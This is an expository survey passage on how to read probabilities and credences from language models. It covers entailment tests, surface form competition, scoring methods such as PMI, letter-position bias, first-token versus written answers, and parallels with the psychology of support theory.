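Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which tell them to be informative and brief. The probability of a text rises with the information it gives the listener and falls with its cost, such as its length. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

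p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ stands for the end of the text. Each side compares saying y with stopping. On the right, the speaker has already said y, so repeating it conveys nothing and the ratio depends only on cost. If the ratio is the same after x, then y conveys nothing new after x either, so x must entail it.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Speakers have no degrees of belief. Each of them takes one complete description of the world to be true.
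- Listeners absorb everything the first time, so speakers gain nothing by repeating themselves.
- The model knows the exact probability of every text, including "yy", which almost nobody writes. Ordinary training does little to correct errors on such rare texts.

Counting sentences in a large body of text is not a practical substitute for an ideal model. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences of text to handle four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had in its training data, and about 10¹⁷ to handle ten-word sentences. But in a tiny artificial language with seven utterances and three possible worlds, simple models trained on text from simulated Gricean speakers did better than chance at telling whether one utterance entailed another.

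Even a perfect test of this kind would not measure credence. It would show that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not how likely it is that John has any cats.

### The entailment test in real models

Two years later, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They subtracted the logarithm of the right-hand ratio from the logarithm of the left-hand ratio. In theory, the result should be about 0 when x entails y and higher otherwise.

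The score predicted entailment better than chance on the general collections, but in the opposite direction from the original theory. Entailed sentences tended to get higher scores than the others, even after the researchers removed contradictory pairs. Models that were better at predicting text generally showed this reversed pattern more clearly. Pairs that tested the words "and" and "or" followed the original theory.

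To find out why, the researchers looked for redundancy in books, news, reviews and other text. They used two classifiers to find sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed, and checked the results by hand. For example, one reviewer complained about a lemon in a beer and then added that it was not an orange. Such sentences made up 0.24% of Wikipedia and 1.88% of one news collection. The researchers estimated that the speakers in the theory would produce at most a few in 100,000. About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier statement, and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

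The reversal probably does not come from speakers repeating themselves for inattentive listeners, because it persisted in a version of the test designed to cancel that effect. Merrill and colleagues suggest that it may come from the way people explain things. People often give detailed reasons before stating a conclusion that follows from them, which makes the conclusion more likely after the reasons. This does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. Errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal.

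The models' probabilities clearly contain information about meaning, but researchers need to know why people say what they say in order to extract it. One well-motivated theory of this predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

### Three distributions for one coin

Even with a perfect theory of speakers, the right probability for a string would depend on the task. Wagner and Abend compare three tasks for a biased coin. In the table, the coin again lands heads 60% of the time. The 0.70 in the first row is made up.

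| Task | Ideal distribution over outputs |
|---|---|
| Complete the text "The coin landed on" | "heads" 0.70, "tails" 0.30, if that is how often writers use each word |
| Predict the next toss | "heads" 1 |
| State the chance of heads | "60%" 1 |

A model that completes a report of a coin toss should give "heads" a probability that matches how often writers put it there. This equals the chance of heads only if the writers saw the toss, always report it faithfully and use one wording for each outcome. Real text may not meet these conditions. Wagner and Abend cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues in which models favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

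If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always predicting "heads" is right 60% of the time, whereas predicting "heads" in 60% of cases and "tails" in 40% is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model can learn to always answer "heads" in post-training. A base model will also give "heads" a probability near 1 if it matches training text that contains predictions by people who want to be right.

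A change of prompt can therefore change the ideal distribution. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" comes next in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, "are" should have a probability near 1, provided it is the most frequent continuation. Hu and Levy (2023) expected a perfect model to give the same probabilities in both cases and treated the gap they found as a shortcoming. Wagner and Abend reply that the gap is to be expected because the two tasks are different.

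When the model states that the chance of heads is 60%, that figure is part of the answer's content, and the string "60%" can itself have a probability of 1. Someone who wants to be accurate then has every reason to give the figure they believe. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction and argue that it is the theoretically sound way to get event probabilities from a language model, unless developers train a separate estimator for the purpose. They admit that the stated figures are often poorly calibrated and that listing a probability for every possible long answer is impractical, but they think better training can improve the figures.

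*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions about chances with the probabilities they gave to the next words of unfinished texts. For two dice, the question asks for the probability that they add up to 7, while the text stops just before the sum. Models did well on the questions, but their next-word probabilities often differed widely from the true chances. Earlier events that had no bearing on the outcome also shifted these probabilities.

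Some of these differences are mistakes by the model rather than effects of a different task. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff. Asked for the chance that a worker called Sam had anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. In an open conversation based on the same statistics, it picked anxiety as Sam's most likely condition, then calculated a probability of 10.54% for anxiety and 14.56% for burnout. Burnout was both the more likely condition and the best answer, so picking anxiety was a mistake.

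The probability of an answer is still related to the chance that it is true, since base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. One plausible reason is that the answers printed after exam questions are nearly always correct. A base model that cannot predict which answer comes next has to spread its probability over the candidates, much as a person who doesn't know the answer would spread their credence.

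## Competition between different wordings of one answer

Many multiple-choice tests score whole phrases instead of letters. A program gives the model the question without the options, calculates the probability of each option as a continuation, and picks the highest. Surface form competition can make this method choose the wrong option. Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced the term, use the question of what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but few people would word the answer that way. "Bathtub" and "A bathtub" are much more likely strings, and neither is an option. "Puddle" can then receive a higher probability than "Whirlpool bath" even if the model would nearly always answer with some kind of bath.

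### Four scores for an answer

Holtzman and colleagues compared four ways of scoring an option y after a question x. The simplest, the raw probability P(y | x), tends to favour short options. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) describes a test item in which the option "moves" is one token and "stays still" is three. Suppose "moves" has a probability of 0.10, and the three tokens of "stays still" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The product of those three is 0.08, so "moves" scores higher.

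Length normalization divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, n:

(1/n) × log P(y | x)

This amounts to comparing the geometric means of the token probabilities. "Stays still" now scores highest, with a mean of 0.43. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the method works partly because the tokens in a vocabulary tend to be about equally frequent, so that length is a rough measure of how improbable a string is in any context. But Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reversal Blessing* that a predictable word, such as "Kong" after "Hong", can inflate an option's score. If "Hong" has a probability of 0.04 and "Kong" then has 0.99, the whole name has a probability of about 0.04 but a geometric mean of 0.20. A city with a one-token name and the same probability would score only 0.04.

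Contextual calibration, an earlier method by Zhao and colleagues, applies a linear correction:

w × P(y | x) + b

w and b are chosen so that all the possible answers get equal scores when the input has no content. This method suits tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", better than questions that each have their own options.

Holtzman and colleagues propose a fourth score, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. It compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral prompt, x₀:

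P(y | x) / P(y | x₀)

For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions that includes the one about the bath, the neutral prompt is "? the answer is:". The ratio shows how many times more probable the option is after the question than after this neutral prompt. The mutual information is the logarithm of this ratio, so it ranks the options in the same order. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare string after either prompt, so its rarity should largely cancel out.

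### What the ratio removes

The earlier split of a string's probability into a message and a choice of words explains when this works. Suppose that y expresses only one message, m, and that writers who express m choose the wording y equally often after either prompt. Then the factor for the wording cancels:

P(y | x) / P(y | x₀) = [P(m | x) × P(y | m)] / [P(m | x₀) × P(y | m)] = P(m | x) / P(m | x₀)

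The table applies this to the question about the most populous nation in North America, using made-up numbers. As before, the wordings of the answer "the United States" have a total probability of 0.80 after the question. After the neutral prompt, their total is 0.04, split between them in the same proportions.

| Answer | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 20 |
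| "U.S. of A." | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 20 |
| "Canada" | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |
| "Belize" | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 |

Both names for the United States now get the same score, and both beat "Canada". But "Belize" gets the highest score, even though the model would give it as its answer once in a thousand times. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) identify this weakness in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. An answer that fits many questions has a high probability after the neutral prompt, which lowers its ratio. The United States is the answer to far more questions than Belize is.

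### Results with GPT-3

In 2021 tests, the ratio often chose answers more accurately than other scoring methods. On OpenBookQA, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 33.2% with raw probabilities, 43.8% with length normalization and 58.0% with the ratio. On CommonsenseQA, the scores were 61.0%, 57.4% and 66.7%. The ratio was best or joint best on ten of 16 tests with this model. Contextual calibration beat it on one of the five tests where Holtzman and colleagues could compare them.

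On some tests, the ratio scored much lower than another method. On HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the right continuation of a passage, it reached 53.5%, against 57.6% for raw probability and 77.2% for length normalization. Many of the wrong continuations sound strange even without the passage, which helps to rule them out, but the ratio discards that information. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the ratio reached 63.3%, against 73.5% for raw probability. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that this is because many of the correct answers are stock phrases.

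The ratio also corrects for length and for phrases that are common regardless of the question, so higher accuracy does not show that competition between wordings was the problem.

### Scoring one fixed sentence after different answers

To isolate the effect of competition, Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, a dataset of causes and effects. In the original format, the prompt is "The bar closed because", and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The flipped format puts each option first, as in "It was crowded so the bar closed" and "It was 3 AM so the bar closed", and the program scores only "the bar closed". Since the scored words are the same in both cases, neither option loses probability to its own synonyms.

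GPT-3 assigned the answer "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first wording was about 55 times as probable as the second. In the flipped format, which scores "the bar closed" after each answer, the log probability was about −12 for both times. GPT-3 answered this question incorrectly in the original format, where "it was crowded" scored higher, and correctly in the flipped one.

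Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw probabilities do worse than the ratio, but their results for the whole dataset only weakly support this.

| Model | Raw probability, original | Raw probability, flipped | Ratio, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 125M | 61.0% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-2 350M | 67.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| GPT-2 760M | 69.8% | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 1.6B | 69.0% | 73.0% | 71.6% |
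| GPT-3 2.7B | 68.4% | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 75.8% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| GPT-3 13B | 79.2% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3 175B | 85.2% | 83.6% | 89.2% |

Flipping the sentences improved the accuracy of raw scoring at four of the eight model sizes, made no difference at one and reduced it at three, including the two largest. If competition explained why the largest model scored 85.2% instead of 89.2%, removing it should have closed the gap, but accuracy fell to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to less natural phrasing in the flipped sentences. That is plausible, but it means the experiment changes both competition and naturalness and cannot separate their effects. Nor is their view supported by the identical results that raw probability, length normalization and the ratio give on flipped COPA, because the three methods must agree when the scored sentence has the same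 length and baseline probability for both options.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind without rewording the sentences. They trained models to predict text from right to left, so that a model could score a question given its answer. They compared these with ordinary models trained on the same data and scored with length normalization. With 8 billion parameters, right-to-left scoring raised accuracy from 45.0% to 48.4% on OpenBookQA and from 39.2% to 45.0% on CommonsenseQA, two tests on which the ratio had helped GPT-3. But it was better on only four of 11 tests, and on HellaSwag its accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary model. Right-to-left models are also slightly worse at predicting text in general, which may explain part of their lower accuracy on those tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that competition alone cannot explain the pattern.

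By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an answer given the question depends partly on how probable the answer was beforehand. Zhang and colleagues tried including this prior probability, but leaving it out worked better on all but two of the tests. Leaving it out amounts to treating every option as equally likely before the question is seen.

### How much difference competition can make

Wiegreffe and colleagues give a formula for the amount of competition. For each option ℓ, let G(ℓ) be the set of all strings that express the same answer, including ℓ itself. Competition is the total probability of the wordings that are not on the list:

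competition = Σ [P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x)], summed over all options ℓ.

Nobody can list every synonym, but it is easy to calculate an upper limit on the probability that goes to other wordings of the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues add up the probabilities of the options as worded and call the total the probability mass on the answer choices, or PMA. All other strings share the rest, so other wordings cannot receive more than 1 − PMA. If the program scores prefixes instead of complete strings, this limit holds only when no option is the beginning of another.

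The limit can rule out any effect on a prediction. Adding the missing synonyms cannot change which option wins if

1 − PMA < P(most probable option) − P(second most probable option).

Suppose "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" are the only answer options and have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35. The probability mass on the answer choices (PMA) is then 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that 0.10 went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for that answer would be 0.45, which is less than the 0.55 for "whirlpool bath".

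The condition fails if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.30 and "puddle" has 0.25, because the options are only 0.05 apart and the other strings share 0.45. If synonyms of "puddle" have 0.10 of that 0.45 and "whirlpool bath" has no synonyms, "puddle" wins by 0.35 to 0.30. But the original choice was not necessarily wrong, since most of the 0.45 may belong to "bathtub", or to strings that express neither answer, such as "I don't know". The limit is therefore a poor estimate of the actual competition when PMA is low.

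### More probability on the options, but not always more right answers

Listing the options in the prompt is a direct way to reduce competition, because it makes the model less likely to use other wordings. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models. The table shows results for four of them on part of MMLU, with one worked example in the prompt. Meta's OPT 30B and OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci are base models, while Google's FLAN-T5 XXL and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 are post-trained. When the options were labeled with letters, the program scored the letters.

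| Model | Prompt | PMA | Accuracy, raw probability | Accuracy, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | Question only | 2.5% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| OPT 30B | With lettered options | 97.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3 davinci | Question only | 4.4% | 38.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3 davinci | With lettered options | 98.7% | 41.2% | 28.8% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | Question only | 3.4% | 34.2% | 39.9% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | With lettered options | 99.4% | 54.3% | 38.3% |
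| text-davinci-003 | Question only | 4.9% | 47.5% | 51.9% |
| text-davinci-003 | With lettered options | 99.9% | 65.3% | 52.9% |

Listing the options left almost no probability for other strings. The share of questions on which competition could not have changed the prediction rose from about 3% to 88% for GPT-3 davinci and from about 4% to 100% for text-davinci-003. The post-trained models also became much more accurate, but OPT 30B became less accurate even though it put nearly all its probability on the options. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 57.4% to 18.4%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

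Wiegreffe and colleagues also removed the question from some prompts. On average, adding only the list of options raised PMA on MMLU from about 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised PMA by 3 percentage points and accuracy by 12. The list mostly determines which wordings the model uses, and the question affects how it ranks them.

The ratio improved accuracy for all four models in the table when the prompt contained only the question, but made three of them much less accurate when the prompt also included lettered options. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio for base models when the prompt omits the options, and raw probability for instruction-tuned models when the prompt includes them.

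### Rewording the options in newer models

Newer models are still sensitive to how the options are worded. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate roughly five alternative wordings of each option, and scored each option by its most probable wording. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the accuracy of the 120-billion-parameter base model Nemotron 3 was 66.5% with the original wordings and 67.1% with the most probable wording of every option. Accuracy rose to 73.5% when only the correct option was scored by its most probable wording.

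Janeiro and colleagues take gains of this last kind as evidence that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing. But taking the highest score over several wordings can only raise an option's score, so doing this for the correct option alone is bound to increase accuracy. Using the best wording for every option is a fairer comparison, and it barely changed the average.

Individual predictions changed much more than the average. In an English model with 1 billion parameters, the rewording turned 102 wrong answers on ARC-Easy into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. One correct option, "Talc is softer than diamonds", had a log probability of −18.5, while its rewording, "Diamond is harder than talc", had −10.5. The second wording is about 3,000 times as probable, although the two statements are true in the same circumstances. Rewording also made wrong options more probable.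 "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations" rose from −30.3 to −12.7 when reworded as "Genes can skip generations", and became more probable than the correct answer.

A controlled experiment by Janeiro and colleagues supports the view that wording can distort comparisons between models. They trained one small model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back, so both saw roughly the same facts in different words. On ARC-Easy, the first model led by 2.3 points with the original options (72.3% to 70.0%), but by only 0.1 points with the best wordings (70.4% to 70.3%).

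The corrected scores did not remove such differences. The researchers also compared an English model with a Spanish one trained on a translation of the same text. The English model led on ARC-Easy by 5.3 percentage points with raw probability, 8.0 with normalization by tokens and 4.4 with the ratio. Part of the gap came from using English prompts for the Spanish model. With worked examples in each model's own language, the gap with raw probability was 2.3 points, and the best wordings reduced it to 0.3. If wording caused the gap, the ratio should have cancelled more of it. One possible reason it did not is that the prompt affects how often a wording is used for a given answer, which the derivation above assumes does not happen. Another is that the models estimate the probabilities of rare strings poorly.

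To measure confidence in an answer, adding up the probabilities of its wordings makes more sense than taking the highest, because the model could give the answer in any of them. The choice made little difference to accuracy. For an English model with 8 billion parameters, the sum gave 57.3% on ARC-Challenge and the maximum gave 56.7%. With six wordings, the sum is at most six times the maximum, and the probabilities of different options often differ by a larger factor. Averaging the log probabilities did worse, at 52.3%, because one awkward paraphrase can lower an option's average a lot.

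Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested how useful the scores are for tracking a model during training. One of their measures was how far the best model scored above chance, relative to the noise in the results. On this measure, the ratio did better in 66% of its comparisons with raw probability and normalization by characters among models with 2 billion parameters, but in only 17% among models with 7 to 9 billion. The larger group had three models, so the drop is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier finding that the ratio helps weaker models most.

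### Why the corrected scores are not credences

Researchers now often choose the score to suit the test. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the ratio for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but normalizes by characters for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and MMLU. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) describes a search for the best mixture of raw probability, mutual information and a length correction for each task and language. Choosing scores this way is sensible for ranking options, but a model's confidence in an answer should not depend on which benchmark the question comes from.

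Qian and colleagues note that only the unnormalized scores are true probabilities of the model. A ratio can exceed 1, as all four do in the table of countries. Turning the ratios into a probability distribution would require dividing each by the sum of the ratios for all possible strings. Wiegreffe and colleagues consider this computationally impractical, and unreliable because models are poorly calibrated on improbable tokens. Dividing by the sum for the listed options is easy, but the result depends on the list. If the options are "USA" and "Canada", "USA" gets 20/30, or 0.67. Adding "Belize" reduces that to 20/130, or 0.15, although the model has received no new information about populations.

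The ratio measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, not how likely the answer is. "Belize" becomes a hundred times more probable after the question but still has a probability of only 0.001. The baseline is also uncertain. *Consistency Without Alignment* rejects a neutral prompt without a list of options because the baseline probabilities depend on the list, including the number of options on it.

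To get an answer's total probability after the question from its ratio, one must multiply the ratio by the answer's total probability after the neutral prompt. For the United States, this gives 20 × 0.04 = 0.80. But the 0.04 is a sum over all the wordings, and anyone who can calculate that sum after the neutral prompt can also calculate it after the question, without using the ratio.

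## How listing and labelling the options changes the probabilities

When a prompt lists the options and a program scores only their letters, different wordings of an answer no longer compete. Researchers usually divide the probability of each letter by the total for all the letters:

P(B | list) = P("B") / [P("A") + P("B") + P("C") + P("D")]

If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.06, 0.72, 0.09 and 0.03, which add up to 0.90, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives B a probability of 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. Rescaling changes little when the letters already have nearly all the probability. But the rescaled probabilities add up to 1 even if the right answer is not on the list, so at best they are credences conditional on one of the listed answers being right.

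### One proposition on different lists

The table gives made-up scores for the question of where Anna lives. In it, a model scores the option "Paris" eight times as high as each of the others.

| Options on the list | Scores | Rescaled figure for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Paris; Lyon; somewhere else | 8 : 1 : 1 | 0.80 |
| Paris; Lyon | 8 : 1 | 0.89 |
| Paris; Lyon; elsewhere in France; outside France | 8 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.73 |

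Removing "somewhere else" raises the figure for Paris to 0.89. This is correct for a conditional credence, since anyone who learns that Anna lives in one of the two cities should become more confident that it is Paris. Splitting "somewhere else" into two options lowers the figure to 0.73, but it should stay at 0.80, because the two new options cover the same possibilities as the old one and should share its 0.10.

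A list without the right answer can produce a very misleading figure. Someone with credences of 0.10 in Lyon and 0.01 in Marseille is fairly sure that Anna lives in neither. If those are the only options, rescaling gives Lyon 0.91. A "none of the above" option would fix this if the model assigned it the remaining 0.89.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared choosing from a list with judging each option separately. They tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a premise could entail a hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. They asked each model which label applied and, in separate prompts, whether each label was correct.

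The three separate probabilities of "yes" added up to 1.14 on average for Jev and 0.71 for Qwen. Probabilities from the list always add up to 1, which hides any such excess or shortfall. For the same label, the two formats differed by 0.091 on average for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen. Rescaling the separate probabilities to sum to 1 reduced Qwen's gap to 0.085 but raised Jev's slightly to 0.096, so most of the disagreement remains even when the totals match.

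The position of the list in the prompt also matters. *Mind the Gap* reports that listing the options before the question cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 63.9% to 48.0%, even with the better placement of the space before the answer letter.

### Preferences for letters and positions

Many models are biased towards certain option letters, regardless of the options' content. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

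| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon Instruct 40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

On 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were split equally among A, B, C and D, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Models from the same family, trained on the same data, were often biased towards different letters. Worked examples in the prompt could also change the bias. Llama 30B was biased against C without examples and towards it with five.

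A model that prefers A may prefer the letter or the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answers were A, B, C and D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 percentage points. Putting the letters in a random order, such as B, D, A, C, barely changed it (5.1 points), but removing the letters reduced it to 1.0. The letters were therefore the main cause of the uneven accuracy in this model. In some others, including Llama 30B, a clear preference for certain positions remained.

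Removing the letters usually lowers accuracy, so it is not a good general solution. For the open models, it also meant scoring whole phrases again, which brought back competition between wordings. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order did not help (6.1 points), and asking it to reason step by step helped only slightly (4.5 points).

### Correcting for the preference

The correction method of Zheng and colleagues, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter depends on two separate factors:

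P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × probability of the option's content

Suppose a model has a letter bias of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and would give Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 as the capital of Australia if the options had no letters. With Canberra as A, the products are 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for A and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for B. After rescaling, Canberra gets 0.78. With Canberra as B, it gets 0.61.

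PriDe estimates the preferences by rotating the options until each one has appeared under every letter, then taking the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities across the rotations. Each letter has been paired with every option once, so the options contribute the same factor to each mean, and the remaining differences are due to the letters. In the example, A's probabilities are 0.78 and 0.39, with a geometric mean of 0.55, while B's are 0.22 and 0.61, with a mean of 0.37. Rescaling these means to sum to 1 gives preferences of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Dividing the observed probabilities by these preferences and rescaling gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 in either order.

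PriDe needs the rotations for only a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applies the average preferences from those to the rest. Preferences estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on others, which supports the assumption that they depend little on a model's knowledge of the subject.

A simpler correction is to average each option's probability over the rotations, which gives Canberra (0.78 + 0.61)/2 = 0.695. Averaging and PriDe both usually increased accuracy. PriDe mostly changed answers with low probabilities, while averaging also changed some with high probabilities and made the distributions much flatter. A researcher who wants a measure of confidence therefore has to choose between two corrected figures.

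Zheng and colleagues describe the PriDe figure as the model's "true belief about the option content". This assumes that reordering the options does not affect how the model judges their content. Neither method corrects for a list that leaves out the right answer or splits an option.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Post-trained models often do not begin an answer with an option's letter. Suppose a model starts with "Sure" 90% of the time, with "C" 6% and with "A" 4%. Rescaling the two letter probabilities to sum to 100% gives 60% for C and 40% for A. If the model nearly always chooses A after "Sure", these figures describe an unrepresentative 10% of its answers.

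In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter with the answer the model wrote, for six post-trained models. They used a classifier to match written answers to options. On MMLU, the two disagreed in 51.4% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.2% for Llama 2 70B, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. For three Mistral models, the rate was between 9.0% and 15.1%. Written answers were also more accurate, at 41.0% against 34.9% for Llama 2 7B and 47.6% against 40.2% for Llama 2 13B. For the other four models, the accuracy gap was less than 2 points.

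The researchers also used 414 survey questions about public issues. On these, the disagreement reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B, partly because the model refused to answer about half of the questions. When it refuses, the letter probabilities may suggest an opinion that the model would not express.

Adding an example to the prompt made the results worse for most models. When the example ended in "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start its answer with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

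Wang and colleagues also presented each survey question with its options in ten different orders. Written answers varied less than first-token choices for five of the six models. Refusals may explain part of this, since a refusal counts as the same answer in every order. *Look at the Text* (2024) also finds written answers more robust than first-token choices.

A single written answer shows which option a model chose, but not how much probability it gave that option. Researchers can ask the question repeatedly and count the answers, but a post-trained model may give the same answer every time even if it is unsure, just as it may always predict "heads" for the biased coin.

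### Support theory

People's probability judgments also depend on how someone describes the possibilities. The psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, called hypotheses, rather than to the events themselves. Each hypothesis A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it in the person's judgment. The judged probability that A rather than B is true, if exactly one of them is, is

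P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The judged probabilities of A and B always add up to 1 under this formula. The difference from probability theory appears when one description names the parts of another. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". Both describe the same event. Support theory assumes that

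s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger)

Naming the parts of a hypothesis, or "unpacking" it, can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them pay more attention to them. In one experiment, some people estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Others estimated 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

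In a study by Koehler and colleagues, 115 people at Stanford knew that a student had taken a certain course and majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They judged the probability of each major one at a time, and only seven gave probabilities that added up to 1 or less.

Support theory attributes the excess to the alternative, which was described in each judgment only as "some other major". Suppose each of the four majors has a support of 3, but people give the alternative only half the combined support of the three majors it includes. Each major then gets a probability of 3/(3 + 4.5) = 0.40, and the four judgments add up to 1.60. The actual totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was atypical, such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues conclude that evidence can raise the judged probability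 of every option at once.

*Medicine in words and numbers* is a closer parallel to the third list in Anna's case. Participants judged how probable each diagnosis was, using either a short list that included an "other" option or a longer list that split this option into several diagnoses. The probabilities added up to more than 100% with both lists, and the excess was larger with the longer one.

### Tests of unpacking in language models

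To test for the unpacking effect, Li and colleagues asked models whether the label was "not X" and whether it was "either Y or Z", two descriptions of the same possibilities. Support theory predicts a higher probability for the second description because it names each possibility. Both models gave it a lower probability, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen.

This was not a strong test of the theory. Every prompt defined all three labels, so naming Y and Z could hardly bring in a possibility the model had left out. Each description also had only one wording, so it is hard to tell an effect of unpacking from an effect of the words "not" and "either". For Qwen, the combined probability of "yes" and "no" was below 0.8 in 29.8% of the "either" questions, which makes its rescaled answers less reliable. A better test would split an "other" option whose contents the prompt does not mention, as in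 the medical study.

Support theory also predicts that separate judgments of three or more exclusive options add up to more than 1. Jev's results did match this prediction, on 159 of the 160 items, but Qwen's totals were below 1 on 132 items.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation almost always added up to 1. Support theory and probability theory both predict this, so the result is not evidence for one over the other.

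### Does dependence on the description rule out credences?

If a credence had to be the same under every description, people would not have credences either, but few philosophers would draw that conclusion from the survey of Stanford students. One reply is that people have coherent credences but report them with errors. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains many mistakes in probability judgment this way, by combining probability theory with random errors in recall.

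Suppose someone estimates a probability by remembering cases and counting them, but misclassifies 10% of them. An event that occurs in a third of cases then gets an average estimate of 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.37. The estimates for three mutually exclusive events like this add up to 1.10 on average, while the estimates for an event and its negation still add up to 1 on average.

This model fits some of Jev's results. An error rate of 14% would produce Jev's average of 0.38 for single labels, rather than the coherent 0.33. The same rate predicts 0.62 for statements that name two labels, which matches Jev's average for "either Y or Z". But Jev's average for "not X" was 0.67, so such errors cannot fully explain its results. They also cannot explain Qwen's total of 0.71, because they can only push the total for three exclusive options above 1.

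*The Bayesian Sampler* describes a related theory, that people judge probabilities from the examples that come to mind. In one experiment, people estimated that a few pages of a novel contained more seven-letter words ending in "-ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position. This is impossible, since every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in the sixth position, but words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of. People who make this mistake have beliefs about the words in novels but draw on only some of them when they estimate.

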